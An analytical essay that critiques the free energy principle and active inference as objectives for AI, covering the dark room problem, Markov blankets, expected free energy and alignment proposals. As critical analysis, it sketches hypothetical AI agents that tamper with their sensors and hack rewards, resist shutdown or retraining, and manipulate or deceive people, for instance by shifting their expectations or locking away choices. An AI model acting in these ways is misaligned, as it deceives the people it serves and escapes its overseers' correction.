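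The organism doesn't need a brain. Sims gives the example of cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. An internal clock switches between them and keeps running without outside signals, so it works like an expectation about when the sun will shine. If phosphate from photosynthesis builds up during the clock's night phase, it alters the protein that runs the clock and resets it, much as a prediction error would correct a belief. Friston and others extend the account to evolution, where each generation updates a species' expectations about its surroundings.

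### The dark room

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise might find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Chris Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If agents may interpret their sensations through any model at all, the claim that they reduce surprise is true by definition. If they have no model and only count how often each sensation occurs, the claim has content, but it implies that they should shut out all sensation.

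Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The entropy of sensations by themselves, H(s), is lowest in a dark room, but the quantity a creature keeps low is H(s|m), its average surprise under its own model m. Suppose a creature's model gives 24% to each of four kinds of daylight scene and 4% to darkness. A day divided equally among the four scenes has an entropy of 2 bits and an average surprise of 2.06 bits. Darkness has an entropy of zero but a surprise of 4.64 bits, so the creature leaves. For a cave animal that expects darkness 96% of the time, darkness has a surprise of only 0.06 bits, so the animal stays.

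Other defenders think this settles the matter. Schwartenbeck and colleagues, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), call the problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, and *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers that one has to work out separately for each species and individual what is being minimised.

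The reply shows that a creature with the right model would avoid the dark, but only while the model stays right. If the creature with the four scenes learned by counting, as the SMiRL agent does in Tetris, its record might start with 4 dark moments out of 100. After another 900 moments in the dark, 904 out of 1,000 would be dark, so darkness would have a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and the creature would have learned to prefer the dark room. Sims raises the same difficulty when he asks why the expectations that keep an animal out of the dark don't update when they turn out to be wrong.

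Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends the free energy principle, argues that a dark room lowers free energy only for a while, because the occupant soon gets hungry, and hunger is surprising to a creature that expects to be fed. This is a good answer for animals. But an AI with a reliable power supply doesn't get hungry unless its designer gives it something like hunger, which means choosing a goal for it.

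### Expectations in place of goals

An expectation can function as a goal, as the smell of food shows. If the animal's model assigns a 90% probability to food being nearby, the smell has a surprisal of 0.43 bits and its absence 1.94 bits, so the animal can lower its surprisal by going where it smells food. If the model assigns 10%, the figures are reversed and the animal avoids the smell. The formula is the same in both cases, so a designer who wanted the animal to eat would have to choose the first model, even if food were in fact nearby only 10% of the time.

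Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, whom Sims quotes, ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. Sims suggests that she takes it because she has a deeper expectation of being well fed. He adds that the deeper such expectations are, the more the expected states look like states with high utility rather than high probability. This seems to concede the main point, since the account was meant to replace utility. Sims then argues that evolution can supply the deep expectations. An AI has no evolutionary history, so its designers or its training must supply them.

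*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) studies the problem with a simulated agent and attributes the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If this is right, an agent can escape the dark room by having a model that is wrong in a useful direction, like the animal that expects food 90% of the time. This solves the behavioural problem, but an error is useful only relative to something the agent is supposed to achieve. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction. Free energy is at its minimum when beliefs and the world fit each other well, but if the model includes preferences, the minimum also depends on what the agent prefers.

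The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that people can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. Suppose a rescue robot is searching for a survivor who has a 5% chance of being alive. If the robot uses one number as both its forecast and its goal, setting that number to 5% gives it little reason to search, while setting it to 95% makes it search but also overstate the survivor's chances to the family. A designer can keep the forecast and the goal separate, as many active-inference designs do with their prior preferences, but those preferences are then goals in the ordinary sense.

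Thornton gives the clearest example of how much the model decides. He imagines four camera robots that are meant to film football from good angles. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently, and one day a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture:

- The first expects pixels to come from light falling on solid objects. It moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
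- The second judges an image by its own statistics and finds blobs unsurprising, so it does nothing.
- The third expects every patch of the picture to have a texture. It wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands the world roughly as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston answered that only one model would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Andy Clark objected that someone must first specify the robots' job and the averaging period. For Friston, the job is to keep free energy low over time, and the second robot looks fairly good by that standard. A designer would reject it because it takes bad pictures, but the formula for free energy doesn't include picture quality.

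### An objective that no lasting system fails

Even if Friston is right about living things, his principle can't determine what an AI should do. He says dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist" and that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to natural selection, where creatures are here because they are fit and fit because they are here. On this reading, every system that persists already satisfies the principle. An AI satisfies it for as long as it keeps running, whether it cures diseases or poisons reservoirs. The only AIs it could exclude are those that don't last, such as one that lets its operators switch it off.

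Hohwy says the free energy principle would be refuted by a creature that did nothing to keep itself within a limited set of states and yet did not disperse. He admits that a rock would fit this description. One response is to restrict the principle to creatures that move around within their range of states. Hohwy also doubts that anyone would consider the refuting creature alive. Neither response would help a designer, who needs a standard that separates good AI systems from bad ones rather than living things from rocks.

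According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the main complaint against the principle is still that it is too general. Some researchers think the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable. Friston has said that the principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability isn't clearly a goal. The philosopher Colin Klein accepts that such a construct may be useful, but sees it as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, that doesn't explain why anything happens. Friston's answer is reasonable for a piece of mathematics, but an objective has to be something a system can fail to achieve.

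Minimising free energy under one particular model is different, because an agent can do that well or badly. Doing it well may still be bad for people. Suppose an AI serves breakfast to someone who picks at random from eight dishes. Its average surprisal is at least 3 bits per breakfast. If it locks the cupboard and serves porridge every day, its model soon learns to predict porridge, and surprisal falls almost to zero. The person's empowerment also falls, from 3 bits to zero. A designer could prevent this by giving the AI a fixed model that always predicts varied breakfasts. The AI might then vary the menu itself, unless the model also predicted that the person would choose.

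### Markov blankets

The principle also requires a boundary between a system and its surroundings. Friston uses a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates internal states μ from external states η. The blanket consists of sensory states s, through which the world affects the system, and active states a, through which the system affects the world. The usual example is the wall of a cell. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) states the condition as

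p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(η | s, a)

Once the state of the blanket is known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. Friston argues that systems whose parts interact only over short distances should generally have such a blanket, and that one can then interpret the internal states as making inferences about the external ones.

A physical boundary doesn't guarantee this condition. Suppose a weather station stands in a place that is either always hot or always cold, with equal probability. Its thermometer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors each day, and its memory holds yesterday's reading. The thermometer is its only source of information about the place. If today's reading is "hot", the chance that the place is hot is 80%. But if yesterday's reading was also "hot", the chance is 94%, and if it was "cold", the chance is 50%. An observer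 who already knows today's reading can therefore learn more about the outside from the memory inside the station.

Several technical criticisms concern gaps of this kind. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave a counterexample to a central step in Friston's original derivation and showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the blanket. They left open whether a repaired version might work. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then studied simple linear systems with random disturbances and found that the required conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which excluded the differences between perception and action typical of living things. A key step also required the system to be effectively cut off from its own history, and the weather station does not meet that condition.

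In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more philosophical objection, arguing that the literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. The original kind, which Judea Pearl introduced in statistics, is a set of variables in a model that lets a statistician ignore the rest. Friston's kind is supposed to be a real boundary with influences flowing across it. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* also describes an objection from 2021, the "Markov blanket trick". If a researcher may draw the blanket after the fact, almost any process can be redescribed as inference, so the claim that a process performs inference becomes hard to falsify.

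Some recent work meets these objections by changing or limiting the claim. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that equations with a blanket structure don't generally lead to a steady state that has one. It instead defines a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time. This would help with the weather station, because the memory adds no information for an observer who has the thermometer's full record. But the definition depends on the environment, so the same device could count as a different type of object somewhere else.

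The paper on Gray–Scott spots tests a blanket condition computationally. The spots are patterns that grow and divide in a simulated chemical reaction, and researchers know every rule that governs them. A condition that such a system could fail has more content than one that a researcher can always satisfy by redrawing the boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) claims less for Markov blankets. It uses them and active inference to redescribe systems whose agency has another basis, and denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent.

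### Whether the principle helps anyone build an AI

Byrnes, who last revised his critique in June 2026, accepts that the free energy principle is true but argues that people can ignore it. Anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, roughly that a living thing maintains itself. Since it applies to bacteria as well as people, he thinks it can't imply much about human brains. He also argues that it can get in the way, using a thermostat as an example. In the language of free energy, a thermostat predicts a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. But an engineer who thinks of it as an ordinary control system can immediately say what happens when the spring sticks, or when two thermostats must both agree before the heater turns on. Byrnes doubts that thinking in terms of prediction would make these questions any easier.

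A common defence of the free energy principle compares it to very general laws of physics. Friston likens it to the principle of least action, which physicists have to work out for each case before it gives the path of any planet. Byrnes replied to a similar comparison that physicists constantly run into such laws when they solve practical problems, but he has yet to see a specific claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it. How easy an explanation seems is partly a matter of taste, and researchers trained in the method may find it natural.

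Another defender told Byrnes that the aim is to define what an agent is in terms compatible with physics, not to design better agents. Being a tautology is less of a problem for a definition. This aim also means that the principle was never meant to be an objective. A third defender accepted that the principle is a tautology but said that active inference is not, because its claims about how agents work might be wrong.

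## Expected free energy and active inference as a design for AI

Active-inference designs score each plan by its expected free energy. An agent can't use variational free energy directly to choose between plans, because variational free energy scores a belief about an observation the agent has already made. Expected free energy depends on what the agent predicts it would observe under that plan and on what its designer wants it to observe. The designer expresses what they want as a probability distribution over observations, which researchers call prior preferences.

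### Two formulas for the same quantity

Researchers often write the expected free energy of a plan as

G = D(F‖T) + average H(o|s)

F is the agent's forecast of its observations under the plan, and T is the prior preferences. The first term, called risk, is the KL divergence of the forecast from the preferences. The second term, called ambiguity, is the uncertainty about an observation o that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state s that caused it. A faulty sensor makes ambiguity high. The agent chooses plans with a low G.

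The same quantity also equals

G = −average log₂ T(o) − information gain

The first term here is the average surprisal of the observations according to the preferences, and the information gain is about the hidden state.

The two formulas give the same result for the animal from the previous section, which thought there was a 50% chance of food nearby. Before it sniffs the air, it expects to smell food with a probability of 50%. If its preferences give that smell a probability of 90%, the risk is 0.74 bits and the ambiguity is 0.72 bits, for a total of 1.46. In the second formula, the average surprisal of 1.74 bits minus the information gain of 0.28 bits is also 1.46. A plan can therefore score well by leading to preferred observations or by teaching the agent something. Burda and colleagues had to add curiosity to the game score as a separate bonus, but expected free energy already includes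 it.

### Staying in or going out

Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room, where it will certainly observe darkness, or go out, where it has a 60% chance of finding food and a 40% chance of finding only darkness. Each observation reveals the state exactly, so there is no ambiguity and G is just the risk. If the preferences give food 90%, staying in scores log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, and going out scores 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) = 0.45 bits. Swapping the preferences reverses the choice:

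| Plan | G if preferences put 90% on food (bits) | G if preferences put 90% on dark (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Go out | 0.45 | 1.08 |

Only the preferences differ between the columns. The formalism does not determine what they should be, so someone has to choose the numbers, whether or not they are called prior beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning, while *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues that desired outcomes are not prior knowledge.

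The formula can also make an agent choose the less reliable of two plans, which a designer might not expect. If the preferences assign food a probability of 90%, a plan that certainly leads to food has a risk of 0.15 bits, while a plan that leads to food 90% of the time has a risk of zero. The agent would choose the second plan because risk measures how far the forecast is from the preferences, not how much food the agent gets. Raising the preference for food to 99.9% nearly removes this effect.

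### Does it follow from free energy?

Friston and others have defended expected free energy with an argument from consistency. If an agent always minimises free energy, it should also expect its plans to minimise free energy in the future. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over them. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) accepts the averaging but shows that it leads to a different quantity, which the paper calls the free energy of the future. Like variational free energy, this quantity is an upper bound on surprisal. In the smell example it is 1.74 bits, and only subtracting the information gain gives the expected free energy of 1.46 bits.

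Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity term is "present by construction" and doesn't come from free energy. They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it counts information gain as a cost. Whether it does depends on how one specifies the preferences. In the smell example the cost cancels out, so the agent would be indifferent to learning. In either case, minimising the free energy of the future gives the agent no reason to explore.

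One proposed alternative to expected free energy is the KL divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. An agent could use the same quantity for both perception and planning. But this divergence doesn't penalize ambiguity, and in the smell example it equals the risk alone, 0.74 bits. An agent with equal preferences for every observation would therefore be drawn to a noisy television.

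Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, agree that variational and expected free energy are very different, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also treats them as distinct. Champion and colleagues tried to derive four common formulas for expected free energy from a single definition. They can recover all four from a definition based on preferences over observations, though two only as upper bounds, and nobody has rigorously justified that definition. A definition based on preferences over hidden states has a justification, but they can recover only two of the formulas from it.

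Even the first derivation restricts the preferences a designer can specify. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor is right 60% of the time, and the designer wants it to give a certain reading 80% of the time. The equations then require one state to have a probability of 200% and the other −100%. They stress that this is a problem for the derivation. Agents that use only one kind of preference can still plan coherently.

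A more recent attempt, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), changes the model instead of the objective. It adds "epistemic priors", which make plans more probable if the agent expects to learn from them. Minimising ordinary variational free energy then minimises expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. The mathematics seems sound, but the researchers chose the priors to produce this result, so they still added curiosity themselves. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* also notes that this method builds the drive for information into the agent's model, and instead uses a constraint that can switch off. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to learning how the world works, but still needs a separate correction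 for planning.

An engineer could ignore this dispute, because a good objective doesn't have to follow from a deeper principle. The dispute matters more for the claim that physics or biology provides the objective. All of these derivations start with a preference distribution that someone has chosen.

### Training language models with a penalty

Nuijten and colleagues point out that one can interpret a preference distribution as a reward, with higher probabilities for outcomes that earn more. Developers of language models use similar mathematics when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A common method is to maximise

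average reward − β × D(new model‖old model)

The penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign gives a variational free energy, in which the old model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence. In the best new model, the probability of each answer is its old probability times 2 to the power of its reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

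Suppose a model answers politely 20% of the time and rudely 80%. If β is 1 and raters give polite answers 3 points and rude answers 0, the best new model is polite 67% of the time. It scores 1.26, compared with 0.68 for a model that is always polite and 0.60 for the old model. If the raters reward rudeness instead, the same method produces a model that is rude 97% of the time, so the free energy formula doesn't help developers choose raters.

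In 2013 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun used a free energy of this form to describe reasoners with limited time or computing power. Their reasoner starts with default behaviour and incurs a penalty, also a KL divergence, for departing from it. With few resources it stays close to the default, and with unlimited resources it always picks the best option according to a utility function, which the theory takes as given. Neither this theory nor the usual training method includes the information gain term found in expected free energy.

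### Preferring what the sensors show

Preferences over observations give an agent a reason to tamper with its sensors. Suppose the agent in the dark room, whose preferences put 90% on food, can also stay in and cover its camera with a picture of food. It would then be certain to observe food, for a score of 0.15 bits. This beats going out, which scores 0.45 bits, an average surprisal of 1.42 bits minus 0.97 bits of information gain. The ambiguity term doesn't penalise the tampering, because an agent that knows it has covered the camera also knows what it will see.

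Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, describes a similar possibility, in which a text-prediction system takes over resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. Kiefer adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

One remedy, similar to Hibbard's, is to define preferences over states of the world. If the designer gives a 90% probability to food actually being there, covering the camera scores 3.32 bits, because the agent knows there is no food behind the picture. Champion and colleagues also consider preferences over states safer, though their reason is that such preferences are always mathematically valid. They warn that the states may be hard to interpret when an agent learns its representation of the world with neural networks. A designer might then be unable to find the variable that represents food, which is de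 Blanc's translation problem.

Another idea is to have the agent keep certain quantities near target values, as a body regulates its temperature. Kiefer thinks that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, and that an objective spread over many local calculations would be at least slightly harder to hack than a single number. Both claims seem plausible, but a robot that regulates a room's temperature could still warm its thermometer instead of the room. Kiefer doesn't rely on either remedy, because he thinks the real problem is that such agents run on digital computers.

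### The argument from hardware

Kiefer argues that AI systems can be deeply aligned with people only if they are capable of valuing anything, and that digital systems are not. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Living things are motivated by a general tendency towards entropy, which their bodies and memories constrain.
2. Random physical fluctuations in a living brain are part of its beliefs and desires, so even deep drives can change.
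3. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations, because they would corrupt its program.
4. A simulated agent therefore serves a rule that it has no motive to question, and a capable one will look for any way to satisfy that rule, including reward hacking.
5. Only a machine whose thinking is inseparable from the physics of its hardware could have values, and so share ours.

People are an awkward example for this argument because they also engage in reward hacking. Kiefer discusses drug use and electrical brain stimulation as cases of it. He replies that addiction is pathological in people, who can have other motives, whereas a pure reward-seeking agent has no grounds for doing anything else. That difference is real, but human addiction still shows that living hardware doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. It is also unclear why a digital agent couldn't have several motives.

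Even if the argument is right, it shows only that a machine of the right kind could have values, not that those values would be good for people. Kiefer accepts that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings by his account, and that agreement about particular goals also depends on things such as culture and learning. A machine that could revise its deepest drives could revise them in ways that harm people. Kiefer recommends great caution about creating complex artificial life.

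His warning that apparent alignment may fail in new circumstances is worth taking seriously even if one rejects the rest of the theory. But a system can do harm without desires in his sense, and people would want a digital system to behave well even if it valued nothing.

### Agents with values of their own

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, also want artificial agents to be the source of their own values, but for a practical reason. A robot in a changing environment has to decide which of the many things it knows are relevant, and checking them all would take too long. A living thing avoids this problem because its needs determine what matters to it. A bacterium, for instance, swims towards food and away from poisons.

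They don't think an artificial agent needs a metabolism. It could instead develop habits of sensing and moving that sustain one another and would break down without continued activity. Things would be good or bad for the agent depending on whether they kept these habits going or disrupted them.

The free energy principle is too general to identify such agents, since it also applies to swinging pendulums. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which is only a way of describing a system, from "adaptive" active inference, in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Their example of adaptive active inference is a simulated bacterium that learned to find food this way.

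Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two objections related to the technical criticisms by Aguilera and colleagues. The objections are that systems in Friston's theory forget their history and interact symmetrically with their surroundings, whereas living things do neither. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that adaptive agents might move between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, which would let their history matter. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the formal models needed to show this.

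If the project succeeded, designers would no longer have to write the preferences, but they would also have less control over them. An agent whose values came from maintaining its own habits would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained. That would be a serious flaw in a powerful AI system, though it may be acceptable in a model of a bacterium.

### Learning other people's preferences

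Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, want an AI to take its preferences from people. In active inference, a person's model of the world includes their preferences, so an AI that could infer this model from what the person observes and does would know what they want. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability the person's model gives to their experiences, and harm as the negative of this quantity, which is surprisal.

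This definition works poorly for people who expect bad things. Suppose someone with chronic pain expects to be in pain on 90% of days. A painful day then counts as 0.15 bits of harm and a painless day as 3.32 bits, so curing her would count as harming her until her expectations changed. Da Costa and colleagues could reply, as Sims did about the lottery ticket, that at a deeper level she expects to be healthy. But the AI would then have to separate her wishes from her forecasts, and her behaviour may be consistent with several ways of separating them.

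An AI could also reduce harm by changing what people expect. If a healthy person expects pain on 10% of days, a painful day counts as 3.32 bits of harm. Persuading her to expect it on 90% of days would reduce this to 0.15 bits without relieving any pain.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this by sketching a version of Asimov's laws, which Salge and Polani tried to replace with empowerment. The robot's preferences are a probability distribution only over how much harm a person suffers, and the probability falls exponentially as harm increases. The robot would learn to obey orders because disobedience causes harm, and to protect itself because it can't help anyone once it is destroyed.

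The matching problem from the dark-room example is more serious here. Suppose the preferences assign a probability of 50% to no harm, 25% to one unit of harm, 12.5% to two units, and so on. A plan that certainly causes no harm then has a risk of 1 bit, while a plan that causes harm with exactly these probabilities has a risk of zero. If the two plans were equally ambiguous, the robot would choose the second, which causes harm half the time. A designer could avoid this by rewarding low harm directly, but the robot would then have an ordinary reward function.

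Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. A rock at rest conforms to a person's expectations without helping them. An AI that understands people well could manipulate them, and even a benevolent one might deceive them for their own good. The robot in the sketch would ignore explicit orders if it thought the person would be better off, so its power to intervene should stay limited until it understands human interests better than people do. How to weigh harm to different people remains an ethical question. The proposal's most useful idea may be that an uncertain AI should ask questions before acting, although that doesn't require defining harm as surprisal.

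### Benchmark results

Nuijten and colleagues tested their method in three small simulated environments. In the T-maze, one of two arms contains a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. The Reactivity Maze is similar, but the agent leaves the cue at a random position and must adapt its next move. It can also settle for a smaller, guaranteed reward. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and can see only nine squares at a time.

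They compared versions with and without epistemic priors. One of the others had a correction for a kind of wishful thinking that arises when an agent assumes it has reached its goal and asks what it must have done. If someone became rich overnight, for example, they may well have bought a lottery ticket, but that doesn't make buying tickets a good plan. These are the percentages of episodes in which each method succeeded:

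| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Preferences and correction | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| Preferences and epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Standard expected free energy | 100 | 61 | not tested |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | not tested |

The epistemic priors clearly helped when the agent had to visit a cue. In DoorKey they made no difference to the success rate, because the agent came across the key and door while moving around. Standard expected free energy did worse in the Reactivity Maze because it scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't account for how the agent would react to what it learns. Sophisticated inference, which searches through possible future beliefs as well as actions, mostly avoided this problem. Nuijten and colleagues couldn't run either method in DoorKey because the existing software has to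 list every possible state and observation.

The agents already had models of how each environment worked, so these experiments tested planning more than learning. AXIOM, an active-inference system from 2025, provides some evidence about learning. According to Da Costa and colleagues, it mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of interaction and needed much less data and computation than deep reinforcement learning systems. Friston is an author of both papers, so this assessment is not independent. Learning a game quickly is also very different from working out what a person wants, and Da Costa and colleagues say that nobody has yet developed agents that can represent others whose models of the world differ from their own.
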